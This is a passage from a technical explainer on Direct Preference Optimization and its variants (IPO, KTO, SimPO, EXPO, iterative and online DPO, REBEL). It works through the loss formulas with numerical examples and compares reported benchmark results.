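The term β log Z appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This works only because both answers respond to the same prompt. Comparing answers to different prompts would leave two different values of Z in the formula.

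In the three-answer example, the probability of preferring C to B is σ(0.973 + 0.027) = σ(1), or about 0.73. The original rewards of 2 and 1 give the same probability. The cancellation also works for whole rankings, because every answer shares the same prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues derive a second loss for ranking data.

### The loss

The best policy π* is unknown, so the last step puts the policy in training, π, in its place and adjusts its parameters to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. For one preference pair, the loss is

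L = −log σ(β log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)))

This is the reward model's loss with r̂ in place of r. The policy keeps its ordinary output layer and needs no linear head, because the reward is computed from its token probabilities.

To compute the loss, a program runs the chosen and rejected answers through both the policy and the reference policy and adds up each answer's token log-probabilities, which gives four totals. For each model, it subtracts the rejected answer's total from the chosen answer's. It then subtracts the reference policy's difference from the policy's, multiplies the result by β and applies −log σ. The core of the code in Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF, takes four lines.

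Unlike PPO, DPO takes its answers from the dataset instead of sampling them from the policy, so it needs no policy gradient. The loss is a smooth function of the policy's parameters, so it can be minimised in the same way as the loss for supervised fine-tuning.

When training begins, the policy is usually a copy of the reference policy. Every log-ratio is then zero, the predicted preference is 50% for every pair, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

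### What one update does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇L = −β σ(r̂(x, y_r) − r̂(x, y_c)) [∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x)]

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so the bracket pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability, according to the policy-defined rewards, that a labeller would have picked the rejected answer. Lambert labels it "how wrong". The same weight appears in the training of a separate reward model. The reference policy is frozen, so its gradient doesn't appear in the bracket, but its probabilities still affect the weight.

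Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-probabilities of the two answers have changed as follows during training.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −40 | −45 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −38 | −50 |
| Log-ratio | 2 | −5 |
| Policy-defined reward | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The difference in reward is 0.7. The predicted probability of the labeller's choice is σ(0.7), or about 0.67, so the loss is about 0.40 and the weight is about 0.33. Before training, the loss was 0.69 and the weight was 0.5, so the pair now affects the policy about a third less strongly than it did at the start.

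That modest change required a large shift in the log-probabilities. The chosen answer was about 150 times as probable as the rejected one under the reference policy, and it is now about 160,000 times as probable. With β = 0.1, this roughly 1,100-fold increase in the ratio implies only a 67% probability that the chosen answer is preferred.

Developers can track these quantities during training. According to the *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face's library of post-training code logs the average policy-defined rewards of chosen and rejected answers, and the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher reward. For this pair, the two rewards would appear as 0.2 and −0.5.

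The weight matters because a log-probability has no lower limit. A loss based only on raising the chosen answer's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's could keep falling forever as the rejected answer became less likely. Rafailov and colleagues tried this method, known as unlikelihood training, on summaries of Reddit posts. For one post about a relationship, the resulting model wrote "girl" followed by "when" repeated dozens of times. Under DPO, the weight on a pair shrinks as the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one grows.

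The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the log-probabilities had instead fallen to −43 for the chosen answer and −55 for the rejected one, the rewards would be −0.3 and −1.0 and the loss would again be 0.40, even though the chosen answer had become less likely (likelihood displacement).

The loss also measures change from the reference policy, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the policy favours the chosen answer. Suppose the reference log-probabilities were −50 for the chosen answer and −40 for the rejected one, and training moved them to −48 and −45. The loss would again be 0.40, but the rejected answer would still be about 20 times as probable as the chosen one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, treat such cases as failures of the equivalence, though they acknowledge that the optimum of the KL-regularised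 objective can also favour the rejected answer.

### Which rewards a policy can represent

A policy-defined reward, β log(π/π_ref), can represent any human preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt give the same preference probabilities, so Rafailov and colleagues put them in one group. They prove that every group contains exactly one policy-defined reward.

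The proof takes any reward r and subtracts β log Z from it. Z depends only on the prompt, so the new reward belongs to the same group as r, and it equals β log(π*/π_ref) by the formula from the second step. In the example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, and so do rewards of 100, 101 and 102.

The theorem requires that β be positive and that the reference policy give every answer a probability above zero. Language models normally meet the second condition because they assign some probability to every token. Raheja and Pochhi caution that the policy-defined reward is still poorly calibrated for answers that are very unlikely under the reference policy.

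The theorem is about functions and doesn't determine what a particular network will learn from a particular dataset. Concluding that DPO and two-stage RLHF produce the same policy requires further assumptions, including that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and are never unanimous. If people always preferred A to B, no finite difference in reward would fit their choices exactly, and the loss would keep falling as the policy moved further from the reference. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) establishes a one-to-one match between policies and rewards when every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the policy is unrestricted.

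The policy class also has to be rich enough that some setting of the network's parameters produces π*, or something very close to it. The derivation of π* allowed the policy to be any distribution, but a real network has a fixed design and a limited number of parameters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case in which the policy class is too restricted and DPO lowers the expected reward even with unlimited preference data.

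Finally, the data must cover the answers that the policy might give. Suppose labellers in the three-answer example only ever compare A with B. The best fit makes B about 1.63 times as probable as A, but it doesn't determine the probability of C. A policy that gives C 99% of the time can fit these comparisons just as well as one that gives it 1% of the time. Two-stage RLHF couldn't determine C's true reward from these comparisons either, but its KL penalty applies to the answers that the policy samples, so it would discourage a large, unsupported move towards C. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO has no performance guarantee when this kind of coverage is missing.

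### What disappears and what stays

DPO removes the separate reward model and everything PPO needs to learn from its scores. The policy generates no answers during training, so there are no answers to score, advantages to estimate or clipped ratios to compute. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count four models in memory for classic two-stage RLHF and two for DPO. Because the reference policy never changes, a developer can also compute its log-probabilities once, store them and unload the model. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half.

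DPO also removes the value model. Rafailov and colleagues relate that model's role in PPO to the constant β log Z, which serves as a baseline when subtracted from the reward. PPO has to learn this baseline. A policy-defined reward doesn't need one, because its form already fixes Z at 1.

However, basic DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset, whereas two-stage RLHF can also use unlabelled prompts. In their 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO policy could use such prompts by labelling new answers itself. Xiao and colleagues add that DPO compares whole answers. If a long chain of reasoning is rejected for one mistake, the update lowers the probability of the correct steps along with the faulty one.

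DPO still needs preference pairs. In the basic procedure, the reference policy produces two answers to each prompt and people choose between them. Developers often prefer to reuse a public dataset, whose answers may come from a model they don't have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers and used it as the reference policy, which makes the dataset's answers more typical of that policy.

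The coefficient β also remains. In PPO it sets a penalty on each sampled answer, and some developers adjust the penalty during training. In DPO it determines how much the answers' probabilities must change to fit a preference. If people prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, the reward difference is 1. With β = 0.5, the policy fits this preference when the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's is about 7 times its value under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, the ratio must be about 22,000 times that value. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference, as it does in two-stage RLHF.

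However, DPO does not measure and correct the policy's divergence from the reference on new answers. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the loss enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, and suggest that this is why DPO overfits more easily than PPO. The developer chooses β before training, and β and the dataset together determine the target policy. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

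### The 2023 comparison with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, GPT-2 Large continued the opening words of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs. They then trained policies in 22 runs, using several methods at different settings, and measured reward and KL divergence.

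DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat even a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain that gap. PPO optimised the objective less well in these runs, perhaps because of the algorithm, its settings or both.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using the human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 judged the results against human-written summaries. With each method at its best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%. PPO's win rate also fell much more at high temperatures. Both policies were then tested on news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. At temperature 0, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%, although PPO had trained on extra unlabelled Reddit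 prompts.

People also compared the two methods' summaries directly and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. When GPT-4 judged this comparison, DPO won 54% of the time if the prompt included conciseness as a criterion, but 47% if the only criterion was how well the summary covered the important points. The four-point gap in the main summarisation test is therefore weak evidence for a difference in quality, though the human judgements also favoured DPO.

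The third task, single-turn dialogue, did not provide a meaningful comparison with PPO. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO matched or exceeded it without generating 128 answers per question.

These experiments were good evidence that DPO could compete with the PPO implementations of the time on fairly small models. The method's simplicity mattered at least as much to its early users. When the paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce two-stage RLHF with open-source tools. Lambert recalls that it took until about autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work well, after which open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 brought it into wide use.

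## Other losses that define the reward through the policy

DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, learns from preference pairs, measures each answer against a reference policy, and sums an answer's token log-probabilities without adjusting for length. Researchers have since changed each of these four choices, often by altering only a line or two of the loss.

One of the preference pairs worked through above shows what the changes do. With β = 0.1, its chosen answer had a log-ratio of 2 and its rejected answer had one of −5. Call the gap between them h:

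h = log(π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)) − log(π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r))

Here h is 7. DPO's loss, −log σ(βh), keeps falling as h grows, so each DPO update on this pair widens the gap further.

### A fixed target for the gap: IPO

An unlimited gap is a problem when preferences are nearly unanimous, as Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. No finite difference in reward fits a unanimous preference, so the best policy never gives the losing answer and the KL penalty has no effect, whatever the value of β. True unanimity may be rare, but a dataset with one label per pair always looks unanimous, even if 20% of people would have chosen the other answer.

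Two-stage RLHF has the same problem in theory. Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the data and gives finite rewards. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their solution starts from a more general objective:

maximise E[Ψ(p(y preferred to y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the fixed policy that produced the dataset, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, setting Ψ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) gives the same best policy as two-stage RLHF and DPO. This function exaggerates differences near certainty, so raising a preference from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the reward, more than the 0.41 added by raising it from 50% to 60%.

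Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets Ψ(p) = p. An answer's reward is then its win rate, the share of comparisons it would win, which can't exceed 1. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(win rate / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1, a formula that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also gives. With β = 0.1, the policy can raise one answer's probability relative to another's by a factor of at most about 22,000.

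It follows that h should equal the difference between the two win rates, divided by β. Nobody knows the win rates, but Azar and colleagues prove that single labels can replace them. The loss for an ordered pair is (h − I/β)², where I is 1 if the labeller preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. Each pair counts in both orders, which gives (h − 1/β)² + h². This sum is smallest at h = 1/(2β), so the loss simplifies to

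L = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. The example pair has a gap of 7 and a loss of 4, so IPO narrows the gap, whereas DPO would widen it. If only 80% of labellers preferred the chosen answer, the conflicting labels would lower IPO's best gap to 3. DPO's best gap would be about 13.9, or infinite if all the labellers agreed.

IPO's objective also makes sense when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because each answer still has a win rate. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this and the limit on the reward as reasons to use IPO.

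*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO's fixed target, a reward gap of 1/2 for every pair, pushes nearly equal answers too far apart and keeps answers too close together when one is much better. Like DPO, IPO can also finish training with the rejected answer still more probable than the chosen one, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves. If the reference log-probabilities are −50 for the chosen answer and −40 for the rejected one, as in the earlier case, IPO with β = 0.1 reaches zero loss when the rejected answer is still about 150 times as probable as the chosen one.

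### Allowing for wrong labels: conservative DPO

Conservative DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry model but assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε:

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh)

This loss is smallest when the predicted preference for the chosen answer is 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, that happens at a gap of about 22. Training on the example pair would still widen its gap of 7, but only to about 22.

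The developer has to guess ε, and the same value applies to easy and difficult comparisons. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If random mistakes explained all their disagreement, each label would be wrong about 16% of the time. Some of the disagreement presumably came from differences in taste, so the real error rate is probably lower.

Lambert lists a related method, offset DPO, which requires the chosen answer to win by a larger margin when the preference is stronger. It needs data on the strength of each preference.

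### Learning from single answers: KTO

Preference pairs can be hard to obtain. A chat service with a thumbs-up button, for example, collects ratings of single answers. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from answers that people have marked good or bad, and does not need two answers to the same prompt.

As *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, KTO draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. With r̂ for the policy-defined reward and z for the reference point, the loss is

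good answer: λ_good [1 − σ(r̂ − z)]

bad answer: λ_bad [1 − σ(z − r̂)]

The reference point is β times the policy's average KL divergence from the reference policy. A developer can use the two λ weights to make bad answers count more in the loss than good ones, or to correct for having many more examples of one kind.

In the example pair, the chosen answer has a reward of 0.2 and the rejected one has a reward of −0.5. If z is 0.1 and both weights are 1, the loss is about 0.48 for the chosen answer and about 0.35 for the rejected one. Training raises the first reward and lowers the second, without comparing the two answers.

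The sigmoid is steepest in the middle, so answers with rewards close to z have the most influence. A good answer whose reward is 5 below z has less than 3% of the maximum influence. DPO, by contrast, would give almost its full weight to a pair in which the chosen answer's reward was 5 below the rejected answer's. KTO's low weight on such answers helps if the label is wrong, but it also means that training may have little effect on good answers that are very unlikely under the policy.

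Applying KTO to preference pairs discards information. If both answers are good and one is slightly better, KTO treats the other as bad. *Explicit Preference Optimization* adds that KTO's training doesn't follow the exact gradient of its loss, which could in principle prevent it from converging.

### Training without a reference policy: ORPO and SimPO

DPO, IPO and KTO all need the reference policy's log-probabilities. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) doesn't. It adds a preference term to the supervised fine-tuning loss, so that one training stage can do both jobs:

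L = −log p(y_c) − λ log σ(log odds(y_c) − log odds(y_r))

Here p(y) is the exponential of the answer's average log-probability per token, and the answer's odds are p(y) / (1 − p(y)). The first term falls only when the chosen answer becomes more likely, which discourages likelihood displacement. The second term falls as the chosen answer's odds rise relative to the rejected answer's.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that ORPO gave better results when it started from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so training in a single stage may not be worthwhile.

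Their own method, simple preference optimization (SimPO), also averages over tokens. Its reward is

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) log π(y|x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss adds a margin γ that the chosen answer has to win by:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − γ)

Suppose the chosen answer in the example has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 50. Their log-probabilities under the policy were −38 and −50, so the averages per token are −1.9 and −1.0, and SimPO ranks the rejected answer higher. With β = 2 and γ = 1, both within the normal range for SimPO, the loss is about 2.86 and the pair has a weight of 0.94, compared with 0.33 under DPO.

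| Loss | What it compares | Value for the example pair | Effect of an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-ratios | Chosen answer leads by 7 | Widens the lead |
| IPO | Log-ratios | Chosen answer leads by 7, target 5 | Narrows the lead |
| SimPO | Average log-probabilities | Chosen answer trails by 0.9 | Works to reverse the order |

Meng and colleagues justify the average by saying that it is close to the measure that guides generation. After DPO training, only about half of the training pairs had a higher average log-probability for the chosen answer. This argument is strongest for beam search, which keeps several candidate answers and often ranks them by that average. Ordinary sampling depends on the probability of the whole answer, and by that measure the chosen answer in the example is already about 160,000 times as likely as the rejected one. (Long answers do have many near-identical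 variants, so the probability of one exact wording understates how often the policy gives that kind of answer.)

The experiments are better evidence for averaging. Without it, each extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so a long chosen answer starts at a disadvantage, and training compensates by inflating the probability of long texts. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging from SimPO, the policy produced long, repetitive answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%. Removing only the margin reduced the win rate to 16.8%. Increasing the margin kept improving how accurately SimPO's reward ranked unseen pairs, but past a certain point the answers got worse.

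Dropping the reference policy cut running time by roughly 20% and peak memory by about 10% in tests. The memory saving disappears if the developer computes DPO's reference log-probabilities beforehand.

It also breaks the connection with the KL-regularised objective. Under DPO, every policy is optimal for its own policy-defined reward. To check this for SimPO, put its reward into the formula for the best policy, which gives

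π_ref(y) × π(y)^(1/|y|)

before rescaling. This is the reference probability multiplied by the policy's typical probability per token, and in general it isn't π. SimPO's reward is therefore a score that its inventors chose because it has useful properties. The same is true of ORPO's odds. The equivalence between DPO and two-stage RLHF doesn't extend to either method, and β in SimPO only sets the scale of the score.

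Nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues still measured fairly small KL divergences, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and language models' tendency to retain what they know. They acknowledge that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate. *Explicit Preference Optimization* warns that training SimPO to convergence is never safe.

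### The case against measuring change from the reference: EXPO

Keeping the reference policy may not regularise training well enough. *Explicit Preference Optimization* examines a broad family of losses, including DPO and IPO, that depend only on how far the policy has moved each answer's probability from its reference value. The paper proves that any such loss that improves the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor must worsen the policy on some prompts where the reference policy is already ideal.

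For example, suppose two prompts each have two possible answers, A and B, and 75% of people prefer A. Suppose the ideal policy also gives A 75% of the time. The reference policy already does so on the first prompt but gives A only 50% of the time on the second. Because the preferences are identical, DPO multiplies the odds of A by the same factor on both prompts, which is 3 when β = 1. This raises the probability of A from 50% to the ideal 75% on the second prompt, but from 75% to 90% on the first.

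Changing β doesn't solve the problem, because DPO and IPO approach the reference policy as β grows and a policy that always gives the most popular answer as β shrinks. The paper proves that no loss in the family lets the policy move smoothly between the reference policy and one that matches people's preferences.

How serious this is depends on the application, as the paper acknowledges. A developer who wants the most popular answer every time would welcome the move from 75% to 90%. But a policy that always gives the majority's answer ignores everyone else and loses variety, which is a reason to match the proportions instead.

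The paper's alternative, explicit preference optimization (EXPO), has two versions. "Explicit" refers to the regularisation, and neither version trains a separate reward model. The first adds two terms:

L = log(1 + π(y_r) / π(y_c)) − λ E[log π(y)]

The first term alone is smallest when the policy matches people's preferences. It is the DPO loss with β = 1 and the reference policy removed, so this version still scores answers by the policy's log-probabilities. The second term averages over answers sampled from the reference policy and pulls the policy back towards the reference. It needs no labels, so it can use extra prompts.

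The second version works with the share of probability that goes to the chosen answer, p = π(y_c) / (π(y_c) + π(y_r)). Its loss is

L = (p − [λ p_ref + (1 − λ)])²

where p_ref is the same share under the reference policy. Averaged over labels, the target is a blend of the reference policy's share and people's preference rate. With λ = 0.5, the first prompt in the example stays at 75% and the second moves from 50% to 62.5%.

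This second loss could work poorly for long answers. The total log-probabilities of two long answers often differ by 10 or more, which puts p so close to 0 or 1 that its gradient almost vanishes. If the chosen answer has a total log-probability 10 lower than the rejected one, the loss is large but an update hardly changes the policy.

In a test with three possible answers and ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, EXPO came close to those values. With a very small β, DPO and IPO put nearly all the probability on one answer. In dialogue tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. EXPO had a higher win rate than DPO, IPO, KTO or SimPO, and its answers were somewhat more varied than DPO's.

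### Preference losses as estimates of a divergence

Recent work offers another way to relate these losses, by treating preference training as the problem of telling two distributions apart. One is the distribution of chosen answers and the other is the distribution of rejected ones. An f-divergence measures the difference between two distributions by averaging a convex function f of the ratio of their probabilities. KL divergence is one example. In the f-GRPO paper, Haldar and colleagues give the general loss as

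L = −E_chosen[g(r̂)] + E_rejected[f*(g(r̂))]

Here r̂ is DPO's policy-defined reward, f* is the convex conjugate of f, and g is an increasing function that keeps the reward within the domain of f*. The minimum loss is minus the f-divergence between the two distributions, so the loss can go lower when they are easier to tell apart.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, match several existing methods to particular divergences. KTO corresponds to total variation, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions can give to any event. The loss in that case is

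½(−E_chosen[σ(r̂)] + E_rejected[σ(r̂)])

This is KTO's loss with z = 0 and equal weights, apart from a constant and the factor of ½. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives binary classifier optimization (BCO), which trains the policy-defined reward to classify single answers as chosen or rejected. DPO applies its sigmoid to the difference between two rewards, so its loss doesn't split into separate terms for chosen and rejected answers.

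The divergence determines how hard training pushes an answer up or down at each level of reward. With reverse KL, the loss is exp(−r̂) for a chosen answer and r̂ for a rejected one, so training pushes a rejected answer down equally hard no matter how low its reward already is. With total variation, the push weakens as the reward moves away from zero.

Haldar, Xing and Song extend the framework to rankings of several answers, with a new loss that gives the most weight to comparisons between answers far apart in the ranking. They prove that at the optimum the policy-defined rewards follow the true order. The policy's probabilities follow it only if β is small enough to overcome the reference policy's bias. IPO has the same problem when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected answer.

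Raheja and Pochhi organise the methods differently, by their model of preferences, their form of regularisation and the data they need. They write IPO with a target reward gap of 1, while Azar and colleagues' objective gives a target of 1/2, so the same value of β has different effects in the two papers.

### How much the choice of loss matters

Lambert says in his lecture on DPO that the algorithm "matters far less than the base model and the data".

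Meng and colleagues' 2024 comparison is useful because they tuned every method's settings. The "Base" models in the table started with only supervised fine-tuning on public data, and then trained on the existing answers in UltraFeedback. The "Instruct" models started as developers' finished chat models. Each generated five new answers per prompt, and a ranking model picked the best and worst as the preference pair. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the answers, and the benchmark adjusts the rates for the judge's bias towards long answers.

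| Method | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

SimPO beat DPO by about 4 to 6 points. Moving from Base to Instruct raised DPO's result by 12 points with Mistral and 22 with Llama. This supports Lambert's view, though the move changed both the starting model and the data. A poor choice of loss could still give much worse results. With Llama 3 Instruct, ORPO scored 12 points below DPO and only 2.5 points above the starting model.

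IPO, KTO and ORPO all scored below DPO in every column, so fixing a theoretical weakness in DPO didn't reliably produce a better policy. The data were all pairs, so the comparison didn't test KTO's main advantage. The order also depends on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, IPO beat DPO with Llama 3 Base, and ORPO beat it with Mistral Instruct.

The 2025 EXPO experiments repeated part of this comparison with the same fine-tuned Llama 3 Base model and Meng and colleagues' best settings for DPO and IPO. DPO scored 16.7%, IPO 13.3% and the second version of EXPO 20.3%. The DPO and IPO scores were both more than a point below the 2024 figures, which the paper attributes to a different batch size and updates to the benchmark. EXPO's 3.6-point lead over DPO is larger than these differences, but it comes from a single comparison. Without the adjustment for length, EXPO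 and DPO tied at 14.6%.

The 2026 ranking experiments used five training runs per method, so their results are less likely to be due to chance. Haldar, Xing and Song trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on rankings of five answers. Their total-variation and reverse-KL losses consistently beat two other ranking methods, one of them a version of DPO. However, they used rankings produced by a reward model and kept only those with clear gaps between neighbouring answers, so the labels were probably cleaner than human ones.

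In all three comparisons, the researchers had designed the winning loss themselves. SimPO's lead over DPO is the best supported, because Meng and colleagues tuned both methods and found the lead with four starting models. Their results also improved significantly when they kept the same loss but improved the data by using a stronger reward model to rank the generated answers.

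## Methods that use both kinds of reward

Meng and colleagues' Instruct experiments already combined the two kinds of reward by using a separate ranking model to choose the training pairs for DPO and the other direct alignment methods. Other combinations use the separate model's scores as numerical targets, or use the policy-defined reward to score responses. Each combination brings back some of what basic DPO had removed, along with some of the extra computation.

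### A separate judge labels fresh answers

Basic DPO trains on answers collected beforehand, and the policy may soon stop producing answers like them. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a measurement from Anthropic's early RLHF work. During training, the average ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model rose above e²⁵, or about 72 billion. A fixed dataset is unlikely to cover answers that were so improbable at the start.

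Online DPO, which Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, replaces the dataset with a loop:

1. Sample two answers to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask a judge, which is a chat model with written instructions, to choose the better one.
3. Update the policy with the DPO loss on that pair, then return to step 1 with the updated policy.

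The update treats the two answers as fixed data, so it needs no policy gradient. Step 3 also works with other losses. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists IPO's squared loss and a hinge loss, which stops widening the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one once it reaches a set margin. Human preferences affect the policy only through the judge's instructions and earlier training.

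Iterative DPO works in large batches. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) developed the framework in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, and Dong and colleagues turned it into a public recipe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

1. Train a scalar reward model on a mixture of public preference datasets.
2. Take 20,000 prompts and sample several answers to each from the current policy, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7.
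3. Score the answers with the reward model and keep the best and worst as a preference pair.
4. Run DPO on the pairs collected so far, with the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference policy.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new prompts, for three rounds in all.

The resulting policy scored 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, compared with 22.5% for offline DPO.

In this method, the comparisons in the public datasets train only the reward model. The policy learns from the reward model's scores on new answers, so the method is two-stage RLHF with DPO in place of PPO. Dong and colleagues point out that PPO could be used at the same step of the loop. Unlike DPO on a fixed dataset, this method lets the developer train on fresh answers and use unlabelled prompts, but it requires training a reward model and generating and scoring answers. It still needs no value model, and the reward model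 needn't be in memory while the policy trains.

In the theoretical version of the algorithm, a second policy explores where the first is most uncertain. Nobody can compute that uncertainty exactly for a large network, so Dong and colleagues pair the best answer with the worst to make their scores as different as possible. They chose a scalar reward model partly because it is faster than comparing every pair.

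Using a separate reward model also brings back its biases. Dong and colleagues' reward model had only a slight bias toward length, with an average correlation of 0.06 between an answer's length and its score, compared with 0.19 for an older public model. Their trained policy still wrote much longer answers than the supervised one. They tested a correction that subtracts a penalty from the score for each token, which is easy to do with a scalar reward model.

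### Which reference policy to use in each round

Some versions of iterative DPO use the previous round's policy as the reference. Xiong and colleagues keep the original one, and argue that updating it resembles optimising the reward with no KL penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose two answers with rewards 2 and 1 start out equally probable, β = 1, and each round fits the rewards perfectly. Updating the reference multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by e (about 2.7) every round, so its probability approaches 1, as it would with no KL penalty. With the original reference, the odds stay at e after the first round.

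| | Original reference | Reference updated each round |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer after round 1 | 73% | 73% |
| After round 2 | 73% | 88% |
| After round 3 | 73% | 95% |

Updating the reference policy after every round lets each new round multiply the odds of the better answer by e again. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in one round but not how far it moves in total, so the number of rounds matters as much as β.

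### Regressing the policy's reward onto a model's scores

Iterative DPO keeps only which of two answers the reward model scored higher, so scores of 5.0 and 4.9 give the same label as scores of 5.0 and 1.0. There is some evidence that the discarded information is useful. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a chat model's numerical scores matched human judgments more often than its choices between two answers did. They used the scores as weights in supervised fine-tuning and reported better results than online DPO with a chat model as judge.

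Another way to keep the size of the difference is to make it the target. With r for the separate model's score and r̂ for the policy-defined reward, the loss for a pair of answers is

L = ([r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)] − [r(y₁) − r(y₂)])²

The unknown constant β log Z cancels, as it does in DPO. In the example pair above, the policy-defined rewards are 0.2 and −0.5, so their gap is 0.7. If the reward model scores the answers 5.0 and 4.9, the target is 0.1 and an update narrows the gap. If it scores them 5.0 and 1.0, the target is 4 and an update widens the gap. In both cases, DPO would widen the gap and IPO would move it towards 0.5.

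If the loss were zero for every possible pair, the policy's log-ratio would equal r/β plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A policy with this log-ratio maximises the KL-regularised objective, so the regression has the same ideal solution as PPO with this reward model.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) applies the loss to a fixed set of answers. "Distillation" means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. This version needs a reward model to score the data once, but it doesn't need new answers.

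REBEL, which Gao, Chang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the loss to fresh pairs. In each round the policy πₜ produces two answers, the reward model scores both, and training fits

(1/η) [log(π(y₁) / πₜ(y₁)) − log(π(y₂) / πₜ(y₂))]

to the difference in scores, where η sets the size of the step. A perfect fit makes the next policy proportional to πₜ(y) exp(η r(y)). REBEL therefore does the work of a reinforcement-learning update without a value model or clipping, though it still has to generate and score answers. Because πₜ changes every round, the drift in the table above applies here as well, unless the developer subtracts a KL charge from the scores.

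A numerical target depends on the accuracy of the reward model's scores. If the reward model overrates the better answer by 3 points, the squared loss trains the policy towards a gap that is 3 points too large, although a chosen-or-rejected label would be unaffected. Fisch and colleagues also propose distilling from a family of reward models, which reduces reliance on any one of them.

The target can come directly from annotators. *iREPO* (Le, Shu and colleagues, 2024) samples several answers from the policy and has a group of people or language models compare every pair. It converts the win counts into a strength w for each answer under the Bradley–Terry model, then regresses the reward gap between the strongest and weakest answers onto log(w_strongest / w_weakest). If the strongest answer is four times as strong as the weakest, the target is about 1.39. This method avoids training a reward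 model but needs many judgements, such as 30 per prompt when five annotators compare four answers. Unanimous judgements are again a problem, because an answer that wins every comparison has no finite strength.

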